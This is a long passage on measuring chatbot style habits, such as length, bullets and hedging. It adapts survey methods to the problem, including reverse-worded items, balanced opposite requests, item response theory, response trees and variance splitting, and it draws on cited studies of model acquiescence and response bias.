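Most of the tests described so far ask for a change in one direction, such as fewer dashes or fewer words, and a model can pass them without following the request. When Freeburg banned em dashes, GPT-5.4 used none, but it had used so few by default that the ban may have done very little. A model that always writes about 90 words will satisfy every request for "under 100 words", so a tester has to ask for a longer response, such as 300 words, to find out that it ignores length requests.

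Survey researchers deal with the same difficulty by using reverse-worded items, and a tester can reverse requests in the same way.

### What reverse wording separates

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer to a questionnaire item as

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for an item worded in the direction of the trait and −1 for a reversed item. Neuroticism, for example, is a tendency to worry and get upset. "I worry about things" is a forward item for it and "I keep my cool" a reversed one. The bias is a tendency to choose higher or lower numbers whatever the item. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

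forward average F = trait + bias

reverse average R = 2m − trait + bias

The trait has opposite signs in the two lines and the bias has the same sign. Subtracting one line from the other therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who averages 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reversed ones has an estimated trait of 4 and a bias of +0.5. Someone who answers 4 to everything has an estimated trait of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. With forward items alone, their scores would be 4.5 and 4, and both would look like worriers.

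The two averages also show what a whole group of respondents differs in. If trait and bias vary independently, F and R each have a variance of V(trait) + V(bias), and their covariance is V(bias) − V(trait). Their correlation is then

ρ = (V(bias) − V(trait)) / (V(bias) + V(trait))

Adding 1 and halving gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = V(bias) / (V(trait) + V(bias)) = (1 + ρ)/2

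A correlation of −1 means respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means they differ only in bias. Noise left in the averages moves the correlation towards 0 and the share towards a half.

### A personality test for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 tuned models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They asked each item in a new conversation, using the wording that people had seen.

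For Neuroticism, forward and reverse averages correlated at −0.82 in people, a bias share of 9%. People who said they worried tended to deny keeping their cool. In models the correlation was +0.68, a bias share of 84%. Models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the other. Across all five traits on the questionnaire, the bias share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

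Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. Leaving them out lowers the Neuroticism correlation to +0.59 and the share to 80%, so they don't explain the result. Larger open-weight models had only slightly less bias than small ones. The proprietary models did better, with a typical bias about equal to the median person's on two traits and roughly twice that on two others.

A share can be high, though, either because respondents differ a lot in bias or because they hardly differ in the trait. Both were true here, since the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", have no clear meaning for a chatbot, which may be one reason the trait estimates varied so little.

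The same bias can make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Researchers usually judge reliability by whether the items go together once they have flipped the scores of the reversed ones. In the model above, with many items of which a proportion p are reversed, the average covariance between items is about

V(trait) + (1 − 2p)² × V(bias)

If no items are reversed, the bias counts in full and looks just like a trait. Reversing a quarter of the items leaves a quarter of the bias's variance, and reversing half cancels the bias.

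Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern across the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them questionnaires and others choices between gambles. (A gamble is "reversed" when the risky option is labeled A instead of B, so that a habit of choosing B isn't mistaken for a taste for risk.) The correlation between an instrument's proportion of reversed items and the average correlation among its items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation among items was 0.61 in models. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability coefficient with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take to mean that a trait was measured well. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52.

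The result doesn't seem to depend on how the models were prompted, because the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten set-ups. It also doesn't come from models misinterpreting words like "not". Keeping only the reversed personality items without a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse averages by at most 0.08.

A test of style requests can't separate style from compliance if every request asks for the same style. A model that passes 50 out of 50 requests to be brief may be following the requests, or it may be brief whatever the user asks for.

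### Balanced requests

Meyer and colleagues studied answers to questionnaires and gambles, not requests about style, so what follows is an adaptation of their method. The tester takes a set of questions and sends each one twice, in separate conversations, once with a request for a feature and once with a request for its opposite. These are *balanced requests*. For length, the two requests could be for 100 and 300 words, with a midpoint of 200. If L is the average length after the request for 100 words and H the average after the request for 300, then

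responsiveness = (H − L)/2

pull = (H + L)/2 − midpoint

*Responsiveness* is how far the replies move when the tester reverses the request. A model that follows both requests exactly scores 100. The pull is the average error that remains whichever of the two requests the tester makes.

| Model | Words when asked for 100 | Words when asked for 300 | Responsiveness | Pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
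| A | 180 | 340 | 80 | +60 |
| B | 260 | 260 | 0 | +60 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 0 | −110 |

Models A and B have the same pull, but A follows most of the request and B ignores it. Model C, the terse model from the start of this section, would score higher than A on any test that asked only for short replies.

In a questionnaire, the half-difference estimates the trait the researcher wants to measure. With balanced requests, it shows how much influence the user had, and the half-sum measures the model's own habits. The tester knows the right lengths in advance and can compare the model's responsiveness with an ideal. A survey researcher can't do this because nobody knows a respondent's true neuroticism.

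Responsiveness is closely related to the persistence share, the part of the gap between default and request that remains. Suppose a model leaves the same share s of the gap whatever the target. Then

responsiveness = (1 − s) × 100

pull = s × (default − 200)

Model A's responsiveness of 80 implies that s is 0.2, and a pull of +60 would then require a default of 500 words. Model B's figures imply a default of 260. The tester can check these defaults by sending the same questions without a length request. If A writes 400 words by default, its default explains 0.2 × 200 = 40 words of the pull. The other 20 must have another cause, such as a tendency to exceed any target.

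Pull should never be reported alone, because errors in opposite directions cancel in its formula. Suppose a model's default is 400 words and the requests are for 200 and 600. If the model closes only three quarters of the gap between its default and each request, it writes 250 and 550 words. Its pull is zero, although the default has affected every reply. The problem appears only in the responsiveness, which is 150 instead of the ideal 200. A tester should therefore use several pairs of targets with different midpoints.

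For bullets, the tester can use the percentage of replies that contain any. If 98% of replies contain bullets when the user asks for them and 20% do when the user asks for none, responsiveness is 39 points out of a possible 50 and the pull is +9 points. As with the persistence share, the result depends on the scale. Model A reaches 80% of the ideal responsiveness when length is measured in words but only 58% when it is measured in the logarithm of the word count.

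The bias share is harder to adapt. The formula (1 + ρ)/2 is valid only if trait and bias vary independently, but responsiveness and pull often won't, because a model that responds less to requests keeps more of its default. A tester with many models can avoid the assumption by computing each model's responsiveness and pull and comparing the two variances. Even then, the result only describes how models differ from one another. If twenty models all wrote 260 words whatever length the user asked for, both variances would be zero, even though users who asked for 100 words got 260.

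### Habit or miscounting

Balanced requests also help to show whether a model misses a length out of habit or because it can't count. Take a model that writes 400 words by default, and ask it for 200 and for 600:

| Cause of the errors | Average when asked for 200 | Average when asked for 600 | Responsiveness (ideal 200) | Pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random miscounting | 200 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
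| A habit of running 60 words over | 260 | 660 | 200 | +60 |
| A pull towards the default | 250 | 550 | 150 | 0 |

A pull towards the default gives average errors in opposite directions when the requests are opposites, which random miscounting would not. But the mistakes that most of Zhang and colleagues' example models made in judging their own length weren't random, and they could produce the same averages.

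One way to tell the two apart is to change the default and keep the request the same. The tester picks one group of questions that the model normally answers in about 200 words and another that it normally answers in about 600, then asks for 300 words on all of them. A model that misjudges the length of a 300-word text should make similar errors in both groups. If the answers instead fall a quarter of the way from 300 words to their usual length, the first group will average 275 words and the second 375. The questions in the first group must offer enough material for 300 words, or a short reply may just mean that the model ran out of things to say.

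Another option is to give the model a word-counting tool and let it revise its draft. This should remove most errors caused by miscounting. If length errors remain, habit is a likelier cause. Their disappearance would be weaker evidence of miscounting than it seems, though, because each count also acts as a reminder of the request.

Features that don't need counting avoid this problem, since a model that uses bullets after a request for prose hasn't miscounted. The direction of failure is still informative. In the bullet example above, the model failed 20% of the requests for no bullets and only 2% of the requests for bullets, so it leans towards bullets. A model that failed 11% of each would have the same responsiveness, 39 points, but no lean either way, and its failures would look more like carelessness or confusion than style.

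### A possible set of opposites

A tester doesn't have to invent all the pairs. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requests, with a program to check each side. They wanted to know which request wins when a developer and a user ask for opposite things, but they also ran every request by itself, which is what a balanced test needs. Several of the pairs concern the default styles discussed here:

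| Feature | One request | Its opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | At most two sentences, under 30 words | A comprehensive, detailed reply |
| Layout | Bullets with sub-bullets | Paragraphs only |
| Hedging | Direct, confident answers | Hedging language |
| Disclaimers | A professional disclaimer at the start | No disclaimers or caveats |
| Emojis | Emojis throughout | None |

When given only one request, each of the eight models tested, which ranged from small open models to Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded at least 94% of the time on average. The models therefore appeared able to follow nearly all the requests in the pairs.

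That figure is less reassuring for requests that a program scores by degree, such as length and hedging. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose the cut-off between success and failure for these requests separately for each model and each pair, partly to maximise the success rate on single requests. This suited their purpose of telling which of two requests a reply had followed. But a cut-off at 260 words would give model A in the earlier example a perfect score, although it writes 180 words when asked for 100. To measure responsiveness, a tester should use the underlying scores, such as the word count, instead of cut-offs.

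The checking programs can also be wrong. One treated any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense, so it accepted a reply in the future tense. Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised 19 of the 41 checkers after reading sample replies. The hedging checker counts hedging words in proportion to length, which can't separate honest doubt from habit. To do that, a tester would still have to compare replies to questions the model can answer with replies to questions it can't.

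Some pairs aren't balanced. The opposite of "one word per line" is a normal paragraph, which nearly any model would write without being asked. Success on the second request therefore isn't evidence of compliance, and the pair can only show whether the model can leave its default. The length pair has a number on only one side, so it can measure how much reply length changes but not how much it should change.

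### Do models agree too much?

Questionnaires can also easily mislead when they test in only one direction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for a tendency to agree, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed.

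In English, all five models chose the answer equivalent to "void" between 31% and 203% more often when the question was in yes-or-no form. When asked whether they disagreed, four of the five again answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral question. Braun concluded that the models were biased towards the word "no" rather than towards agreeing or disagreeing. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

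However, the comparison for the "disagree" question is doubtful. A "no" to that question means the clause is valid, which was the first option in the neutral version, not the second. Llama 3.1 8B chose that first option 2,915 times out of 3,394, so a consistent model would have answered "no" about 2,915 times. It did so only 1,390 times. The neutral question always listed the same option first, so its counts may also include a preference for whichever option comes first.

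The half-sum doesn't need the neutral question. A model that judges every clause consistently will say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its average rate of "yes" over the two must be 50%, whatever it thinks of the clauses. Braun's English counts give these rates:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
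| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. In Polish, all five averages are above 50%, and in German two are. These results count against a general tendency to say "no", but they aren't strong evidence of a general tendency to agree, because Braun used only one wording per version and a model that misread "disagree" would distort the average.

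In a larger study, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item workplace survey as each person. They measured agreement with a balanced index, which averages the forward and reversed items so that opinions cancel out, and compared the result with the answers of 263 employees. On average, the models agreed slightly more than the employees did, by 0.24 of a standard deviation (the usual spread between people). Individual models ranged from 0.54 standard deviations below the employees to 1.26 above.

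An earlier version of that study reported a much larger shift for one model, GPT-5.4 mini. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) explain in *Probable but Not Valid* that the original index subtracted the reversed items from the forward ones instead of averaging them. It therefore measured how consistently respondents followed the items' content, which is nearly the opposite of blind agreement. Model and human answers to reversed items were also coded in opposite directions. Correcting both errors reduced the model's shift from +1.29 to +0.21.

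The later study covered 47 models that write text, and their median shift was also +0.21. The median model agreed with forward items 1.20 standard deviations less than people did and with reversed items 1.40 more, so the two differences nearly cancelled. On these scales, the gap between the averages for forward and reversed items was 2.00 points in people and 1.20 in the median model. In the terms used for balanced requests, the models had low responsiveness and almost no pull.

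The same study tested 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for each step of a scale instead of text. Their shifts ranged from −0.27 to +3.54. Some of the large values probably come from models misreading the items. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed with forward items slightly less than people did but with reversed items far more, by 6.20 standard deviations. For "I usually resist new ideas", it averaged 3.86 out of 5, while people averaged 1.86. It seems to have answered most of the negative statements as if they were positive, and this counted as agreement in the half-sum.

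Balanced requests have the same blind spot, which matters because Zhan and colleagues found that models follow negatively worded length requests much less often than positive ones. If a tester pairs "Use bullet points" with "Don't use bullet points", a model that handles negation badly will appear to have a pull towards bullets. A safer design uses a positive pair, "Use bullet points" and "Write in prose", and a negative pair, "Don't use bullet points" and "Don't write in prose". If the pull towards bullets is stylistic, it should appear in both pairs. If the model is only missing the negation, neither pair should show a pull, but responsiveness should turn negative in the negative pair, since the model would use bullets when told not to use them and write prose when told not to write it.

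### A small average shift and a large bias share

The median shift of 0.21 may seem hard to reconcile with Meyer and colleagues' finding that bias accounts for more than 80% of the differences between models. But a median describes where the models are centred, whereas a bias share describes how they spread out. Suppose five models have these values, measured from the midpoint of a scale:

| Model | Trait | Bias |
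| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +0.3 | +1.0 |

The average and median bias are both zero, but the variance of the bias is 0.5 and that of the trait is 0.072, so the bias share of the total variance is 0.5/0.572, or 87%. Similarly, a group of chatbots could have an average length bias of zero even though half of them write far too much and the other half far too little.

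Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models play different employees, and report that within each of the 31 models they tested repeatedly, forward and reversed answers correlated negatively across those employees, as they do in people. Meyer and colleagues, who compared models with no character to play, found a positive correlation. A profile can lead a model to answer as an enthusiast one time and as a sceptic the next, which adds the trait variation that the personality test lacked. A model can therefore follow a role reasonably well and still differ from other models mainly in bias.

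### The same arithmetic, perhaps a different cause

Balanced requests measure a habit without explaining it, and the questionnaire bias may have little in common with bullets and long replies. Meyer and colleagues argue that the bias doesn't seem to come from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. If post-training had taught models to please users, nearly all of them would lean towards agreement, but the biases ran in both directions. If it had taught them to present themselves favourably, the effect would have appeared as a trait, such as low neuroticism, rather than as bias. Default styles do have some well-documented causes in post-training, such as rewards that favour long replies. Balanced requests may still work for measuring these styles, even if their causes differ from those of the questionnaire bias.

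The argument is stronger against a bias shared by all developers than against post-training as the cause. In the study of 37 models by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, all six Claude models agreed less than the employees did, and all five OpenAI models agreed more. If developers' training biases their models in different directions, a mixed group of models will show biases in both directions. Meyer and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and they suggest testing base models too, which would be a more direct check.

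They also found that a model's bias was more stable within one type of instrument than between questionnaires and gambles. A tester should therefore expect to measure pull separately for length, bullets and hedging, because a strong pull on one may not predict the others.

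## Statistical models of response style applied to chatbot replies

With balanced requests, a tester can describe a chatbot by two numbers, its responsiveness and its pull, but both depend on which questions the tester chose. Survey researchers have statistical models that allow for differences between questions, and some of these models can estimate several response styles at once. A few studies have applied such models to chatbots' questionnaire answers and ratings, but using them on style requests is still a proposal.

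### Counting a habit across unrelated items

Greenleaf's method measures extreme response style by counting a respondent's extreme answers, as Costa and Hauck (2019) describe in *Methods for the Control of Extreme Response Styles in Self-Report Instruments*. The researcher picks items on different subjects whose answers hardly correlate and have similar distributions over the scale. On a five-point scale, each 1 or 5 counts as 1 and every other answer as 0, and the sum is the respondent's extreme-style index.

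Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend 5 items per style in an ordinary survey and 10 to 14 in a study of response styles. Those numbers are small for measuring a weak style. When n recoded items have an average correlation of r, the reliability of their sum is about nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). If r is 0.1, the reliability is 0.36 for 5 items, 0.61 for 14 and 0.85 for 50. Few people would answer 50 extra items, but a chatbot can do so in minutes.

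To measure a chatbot's habit of using bullet points, a tester could give it unrelated prompts, such as requests for a letter of condolence, a wedding toast and an explanation of the tides, and calculate the share of replies that contain bullets. Repeating the prompts with a request for prose would give a second index, the share of replies that still contain them.

The method can't separate response style from opinion when the items share a subject. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's workplace survey, 27.0% of employees' answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with 2.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's. The model may avoid the ends of scales, or it may have given the employees it played moderate views about work. The count fits both explanations. Similarly, fifty cooking prompts would mostly measure how a chatbot writes recipes, not how it writes in general.

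*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) shows why the index is useful. The study compared chatbots' answers on values with those of Europeans, and it included an artificial respondent that always picks the midpoint. This respondent has no opinions, so any difference in how well it matches social groups must come from response style. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answer is 0.25 away from an answer of 0.25 or 0.75, and 0.5 away from an answer of 0 or 1.

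### A style factor with equal loadings

Billiet and McClendon's method needs balanced items, half of them reversed. Each answer is modelled as

answer = item average + λ × trait + γ × style + error

Trait and style are latent variables, which software estimates from the correlations among the answers. The trait loading λ is positive for forward items and negative for reversed ones, and it can vary by item, so a vague item can count for less. The style loading γ is the same for every item. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas explain that the equations have no unique solution without some such restriction. But equal style loadings imply that a person who agrees too readily does so by the same amount on every item, which is doubtful if people agree most readily when they are unsure.

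*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* gives an example from the German population, using a four-item scale that measures whether people feel in control of their lives or at the mercy of outside forces. A model with one trait fitted the answers poorly and a model with two traits fitted well, which would normally suggest two distinct attitudes. But a model with one trait plus an acquiescence factor fitted almost as well, and the researchers preferred it because it was simpler. That choice is reasonable, though the fits were too similar to establish which model is correct.

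The method covers only acquiescence, and it counts a misread item as agreement. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is almost never a good way to deal with response bias. In the chatbot version, the chatbots would be the respondents, the requests would be the items, and the style factor would be a tendency to use more bullets after either request. The objection to reversed items is weaker here, because a tester can word both of the balanced requests positively.

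### Item response theory

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models in which the probability of an answer depends on a latent variable of the respondent and on properties of the item. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits this formula to chatbots' results on benchmark questions, with θ as the chatbot's ability and b as the question's difficulty. Developers use the same curve to fit reward models, with the difference between two replies' scores in place of ability minus difficulty.

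A rating scale has a threshold between each pair of neighbouring answers. Henninger (2019), in *Psychometric modeling as a tool to investigate heterogeneous response scale use*, describes how researchers add a response style as another latent variable with a weight for each answer. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) make both ends of a five-point scale more likely as the style gets stronger. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, three invented people would answer like this:

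| Trait | Extreme style | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| 0 | 2 | 24% | 14% | 24% | 14% | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 6% | 26% | 42% | 26% |

The last two people choose 5 about equally often, although only one of them has an opinion above the middle. A single answer can't distinguish them, but over many items the person with the extreme style also chooses 1 often, so the analysis discounts their 5s.

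This correction can change how respondents rank. Costa and Hauck repeat an example by Jin and Wang in which three respondents have the same score of 2.80 but gave 4, 6 and 18 extreme answers. Their trait estimates are −1.47, −1.54 and −1.70 without the correction and −1.66, −1.42 and −1.32 with it, which reverses their order.

Researchers disagree on how to specify the style. Henninger reports that Bolt and Johnson estimated the style dimension from the data and interpreted it afterwards, while others fix the weights in advance, at (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) or at values such as (2, 1, 0, 1, 2). Some treat extreme and midpoint style as opposite ends of one dimension, and others treat them as two dimensions. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* points out that this choice affects both the trait estimates and the form of the correction.

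For bullets, the proposed version has a habit and a compliance value for each chatbot and a need for each prompt:

log-odds of bullets = habit + need + compliance × request

The request is +1 if the user asks for bullets, −1 if the user asks for prose and 0 if there is no request. Here is a chatbot with a habit of 1 and a compliance of 2:

| Prompt | No request | Bullets requested | Prose requested | Persistence share |
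| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain a concept (need 0) | 73% | 95% | 27% | 0.37 |
| Give instructions (need 2) | 95% | 99% | 73% | 0.77 |

The chatbot is the same in both rows, but the persistence share doubles because the second prompt invites a list. A tester who tried one chatbot on essays and another on instructions could easily mistake the effect of the prompts for a fault in the second chatbot. Estimating how strongly each prompt invites a list avoids this mistake, provided that the chatbots share some prompts and that the same prompts tend to produce lists from each of them.

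The method can't give a precise estimate of compliance when a model complies perfectly. In Freeburg's essays, four of the five models that used the most Markdown stopped using it entirely when asked. When the rate is exactly zero, the fit keeps improving as the estimated compliance value increases, so the data can show only that compliance is high.

Researchers already use item response theory on chatbots that act as judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) has a judge rate the same replies under several versions of its prompt, such as one with a typo and one that is paraphrased. The statistical model gives each version its own thresholds but keeps the quality of a reply the same across versions. A tester who relies on a judge to score hedging could use this method directly to find out how much of a score comes from the wording of the judge's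 instructions.

### Response trees

A *response tree*, the method associated with Böckenholt, treats an answer as the outcome of a series of yes-or-no questions. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) gives a tree for a four-point scale, in which one question is whether the respondent agrees and the next is whether the answer is strong or weak. Each question has its own equation and latent variable, so the model can separate the respondent's opinion, reflected in whether they agree, from their response style, reflected in how strongly they answer. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) describes a tree for a five-point scale, where the first question can be whether the respondent picks the midpoint.

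A tree for style requests could start with whether the reply misses the request and continue, if it does, with whether it misses towards the default. Suppose a chatbot normally writes 400 words, and a tester asks for 100 and accepts anything from 90 to 110. Of 200 replies, 60 miss, and 54 of those are too long. Then

override rate = 60/200 × 54/60 = 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%

The two parts are more informative than their product:

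| | Misses the request | Share of misses towards the default | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This chatbot | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| An erratic chatbot | 54% | 50% | 27% |

The erratic chatbot misses nearly twice as often, but equally in both directions, as it would if it were miscounting. Its 27% on the long side is therefore probably mostly miscounts. The first chatbot's 54–6 split is far too uneven to be chance, though a habit of overshooting every target could also produce it.

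The tester records every reply as two *pseudo-items* to estimate a latent variable for each question. The first is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for a miss towards the default, 0 for a miss the other way and blank if the reply complied. The blanks are the method's weak point, because a chatbot that misses 2% of 200 requests leaves only four replies to show which way it leans. The order of the questions is also the researcher's assumption, since whether a chatbot complies needn't be settled before how it fails.

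Plieninger (2018), in *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics*, extended tree models to acquiescence and found that researchers had been using two different ideas of it. In a *mixture*, a respondent agrees with some items regardless of content and answers the rest sincerely. In a *shift*, every answer moves a little towards agreement. The same distinction applies to chatbots. If a chatbot's default is 400 words, a user asks for 100, and the replies average 175, the persistence share is 0.25. That could mean that every reply has about 175 words (a shift), or that a quarter have 400 and the rest have 100 (a mixture). A tester can tell which it is by plotting the reply lengths. In a mixture, asking for another attempt would usually help, but in a shift the user would do better to ask for fewer words than they want.

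### Anchoring vignettes

Two people may mean different things by the same rating. King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes* to address this problem. These are short descriptions of invented people that every respondent rates on the same scale they use for themselves. For example, two residents might each rate how well their council listens to them at 3 out of 5, then rate the case of a woman whose letter got a polite reply but no action. If the first gives her case a 2 and the second gives it a 4, the first feels better treated than the woman and the second feels worse treated, even though they rated themselves the same.

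This works only if respondents understand the vignette the same way and rate it by the standard they use for themselves. It also lengthens the questionnaire.

Judges that score chatbot replies need something similar. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had language models score texts on different rating scales. Changing one element of a scale's design moved scores by about 0.10 on a range from 0 to 1 and put about 20% of texts in a different category. So a tester could mix a few fixed replies into every batch and report where the other replies fall among them. The fixed replies might include one with no hedges, one with a single hedge and one that hedges every sentence.

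*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) takes a related approach, using written anchors. Each point on its scale has a fixed statement, from "Terrible" with an account of constant frustration to "Excellent" with an account of a smooth experience. The method places a free-text answer on the scale by comparing its meaning with these statements. Because nobody rates the anchors, they standardise the scale but don't show how a particular respondent uses it.

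Vignettes might also help with requests that contain no number, such as "Keep it short". The tester could show the chatbot texts of 50, 150 and 300 words and ask whether each is short or long. If it calls the 150-word text long but writes 300 words when asked for a short reply, a different understanding of "short" is unlikely to explain the reply's length. But a chatbot may judge length by one standard and write by another, which would break the method's second condition.

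### Splitting the variance

When several chatbots answer the same prompts under the same requests, a tester can divide the variance in reply length among these sources:

| Source | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot | Some chatbots write more than others overall |
| Prompt | Some questions need longer answers |
| Request | Replies get longer when users ask for more |
| Chatbot × prompt | Some chatbots write unusually long replies to certain questions |
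| Chatbot × request | Some chatbots respond more to requests than others |
| Prompt × request | Some questions are hard to answer briefly |
| Chatbot × prompt × request | Some chatbots ignore requests only on certain questions |
| Repetition | Replies differ even when everything else is the same |

An interaction is the variation left over after adding up the separate effects of chatbot and request. In the balanced requests, models A and B were asked for 100 and 300 words. A wrote 180 and 340, and B wrote 260 both times. Both average 260, so the chatbot term is zero, and comparing average lengths would miss the only difference between them, which is that only A adjusted its length to the request. That difference appears in the chatbot × request term, which accounts for half the variance. The request accounts for the other half.

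*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a simpler breakdown of the variance in the scores that seven language models gave to the same calls. Differences between the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, consistent differences between the models for 33.4%, and particular combinations of model and call for the remaining 32.2%. For two of the qualities scored, differences between the calls accounted for only 13% and 4%.

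The split also helps a tester decide how to divide a fixed number of replies between prompts and repetitions. Suppose a chatbot's reply length, relative to other chatbots on the same prompts, has a standard deviation of 30 words between prompts and 50 words between repetitions of the same prompt. With fifty replies, the standard error of its average relative length is 31 words for one prompt repeated fifty times, 12 words for ten prompts repeated five times each, and 8 words for fifty prompts used once each. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than adding repetitions. But with only one reply per combination, the tester can't separate random variation from the highest-order interaction, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three.

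*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more replies reduces the variation from items, prompt wordings and repetitions, but not the effects of a fixed temperature setting or scoring method. (Temperature controls how random a chatbot's choice of words is.) For example, if a single judge is biased towards one chatbot, adding prompts won't correct the bias, but adding judges might.

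### Few chatbots, many relatives

Survey models normally rely on hundreds or thousands of respondents, but a chatbot study may have only eight chatbots. If the chatbots' habits follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance between them runs from less than half the estimate to about four times it. Collecting more replies from each chatbot doesn't narrow this interval. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against treating individual replies as separate participants, and recommends that studies with very few language models present their comparisons as descriptions of those models only.

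Chatbots also resemble one another. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the reasons, including shared pretraining text, similar later training and *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a collection of 349 models and 60% of the time in one of 71. These rates are about double what one would expect, or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so a study may gain little from adding only the best chatbots.

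Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*. If n respondents have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated ρ at 0.52 for five models that classified software, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent models. At that correlation, even twenty would be worth only 1.8. Those were yes-or-no judgements, and habits of style may correlate less, but nobody should assume that they don't correlate.

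When a study covers few models, a single one can produce a factor. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, analysed the errors of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, although it looks like a response style of language models in general. Without that model, only a smaller pattern remained, which Ali links partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

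A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did for 17 developer families. This exposes any factor that depends on one family. It can't solve the deeper problem, raised in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), that factor analysis requires a sample from a population of respondents and it is unclear what that population would be for language models.

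### A forced-choice test of nine models

One way to get more respondents is to have each model play many people. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* to study socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. They invented 50 people with known personality profiles and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. Each model did this once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

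The questionnaire had two formats. In one, the model rated 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the other, it compared the same statements in 30 pairs, indicating which described the person better and by how much. The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were about equally flattering, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". To match them, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

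They scored the separate ratings with an item response model that has a latent variable for each of the five traits. For pairs, they gave each statement a latent appeal, based on the person's traits, and made the answer depend on

(appeal of the right statement − appeal of the left statement) / √2

If the wish to impress adds the same amount to the scores for both statements, subtracting one score from the other removes it. The subtraction would also remove a tendency to agree with everything.

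The effect of the instruction was measured as the average change in a trait score divided by the standard deviation of that change across the 50 people. With separate ratings, scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the flattering direction, about as much as the scores of people told to fake. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

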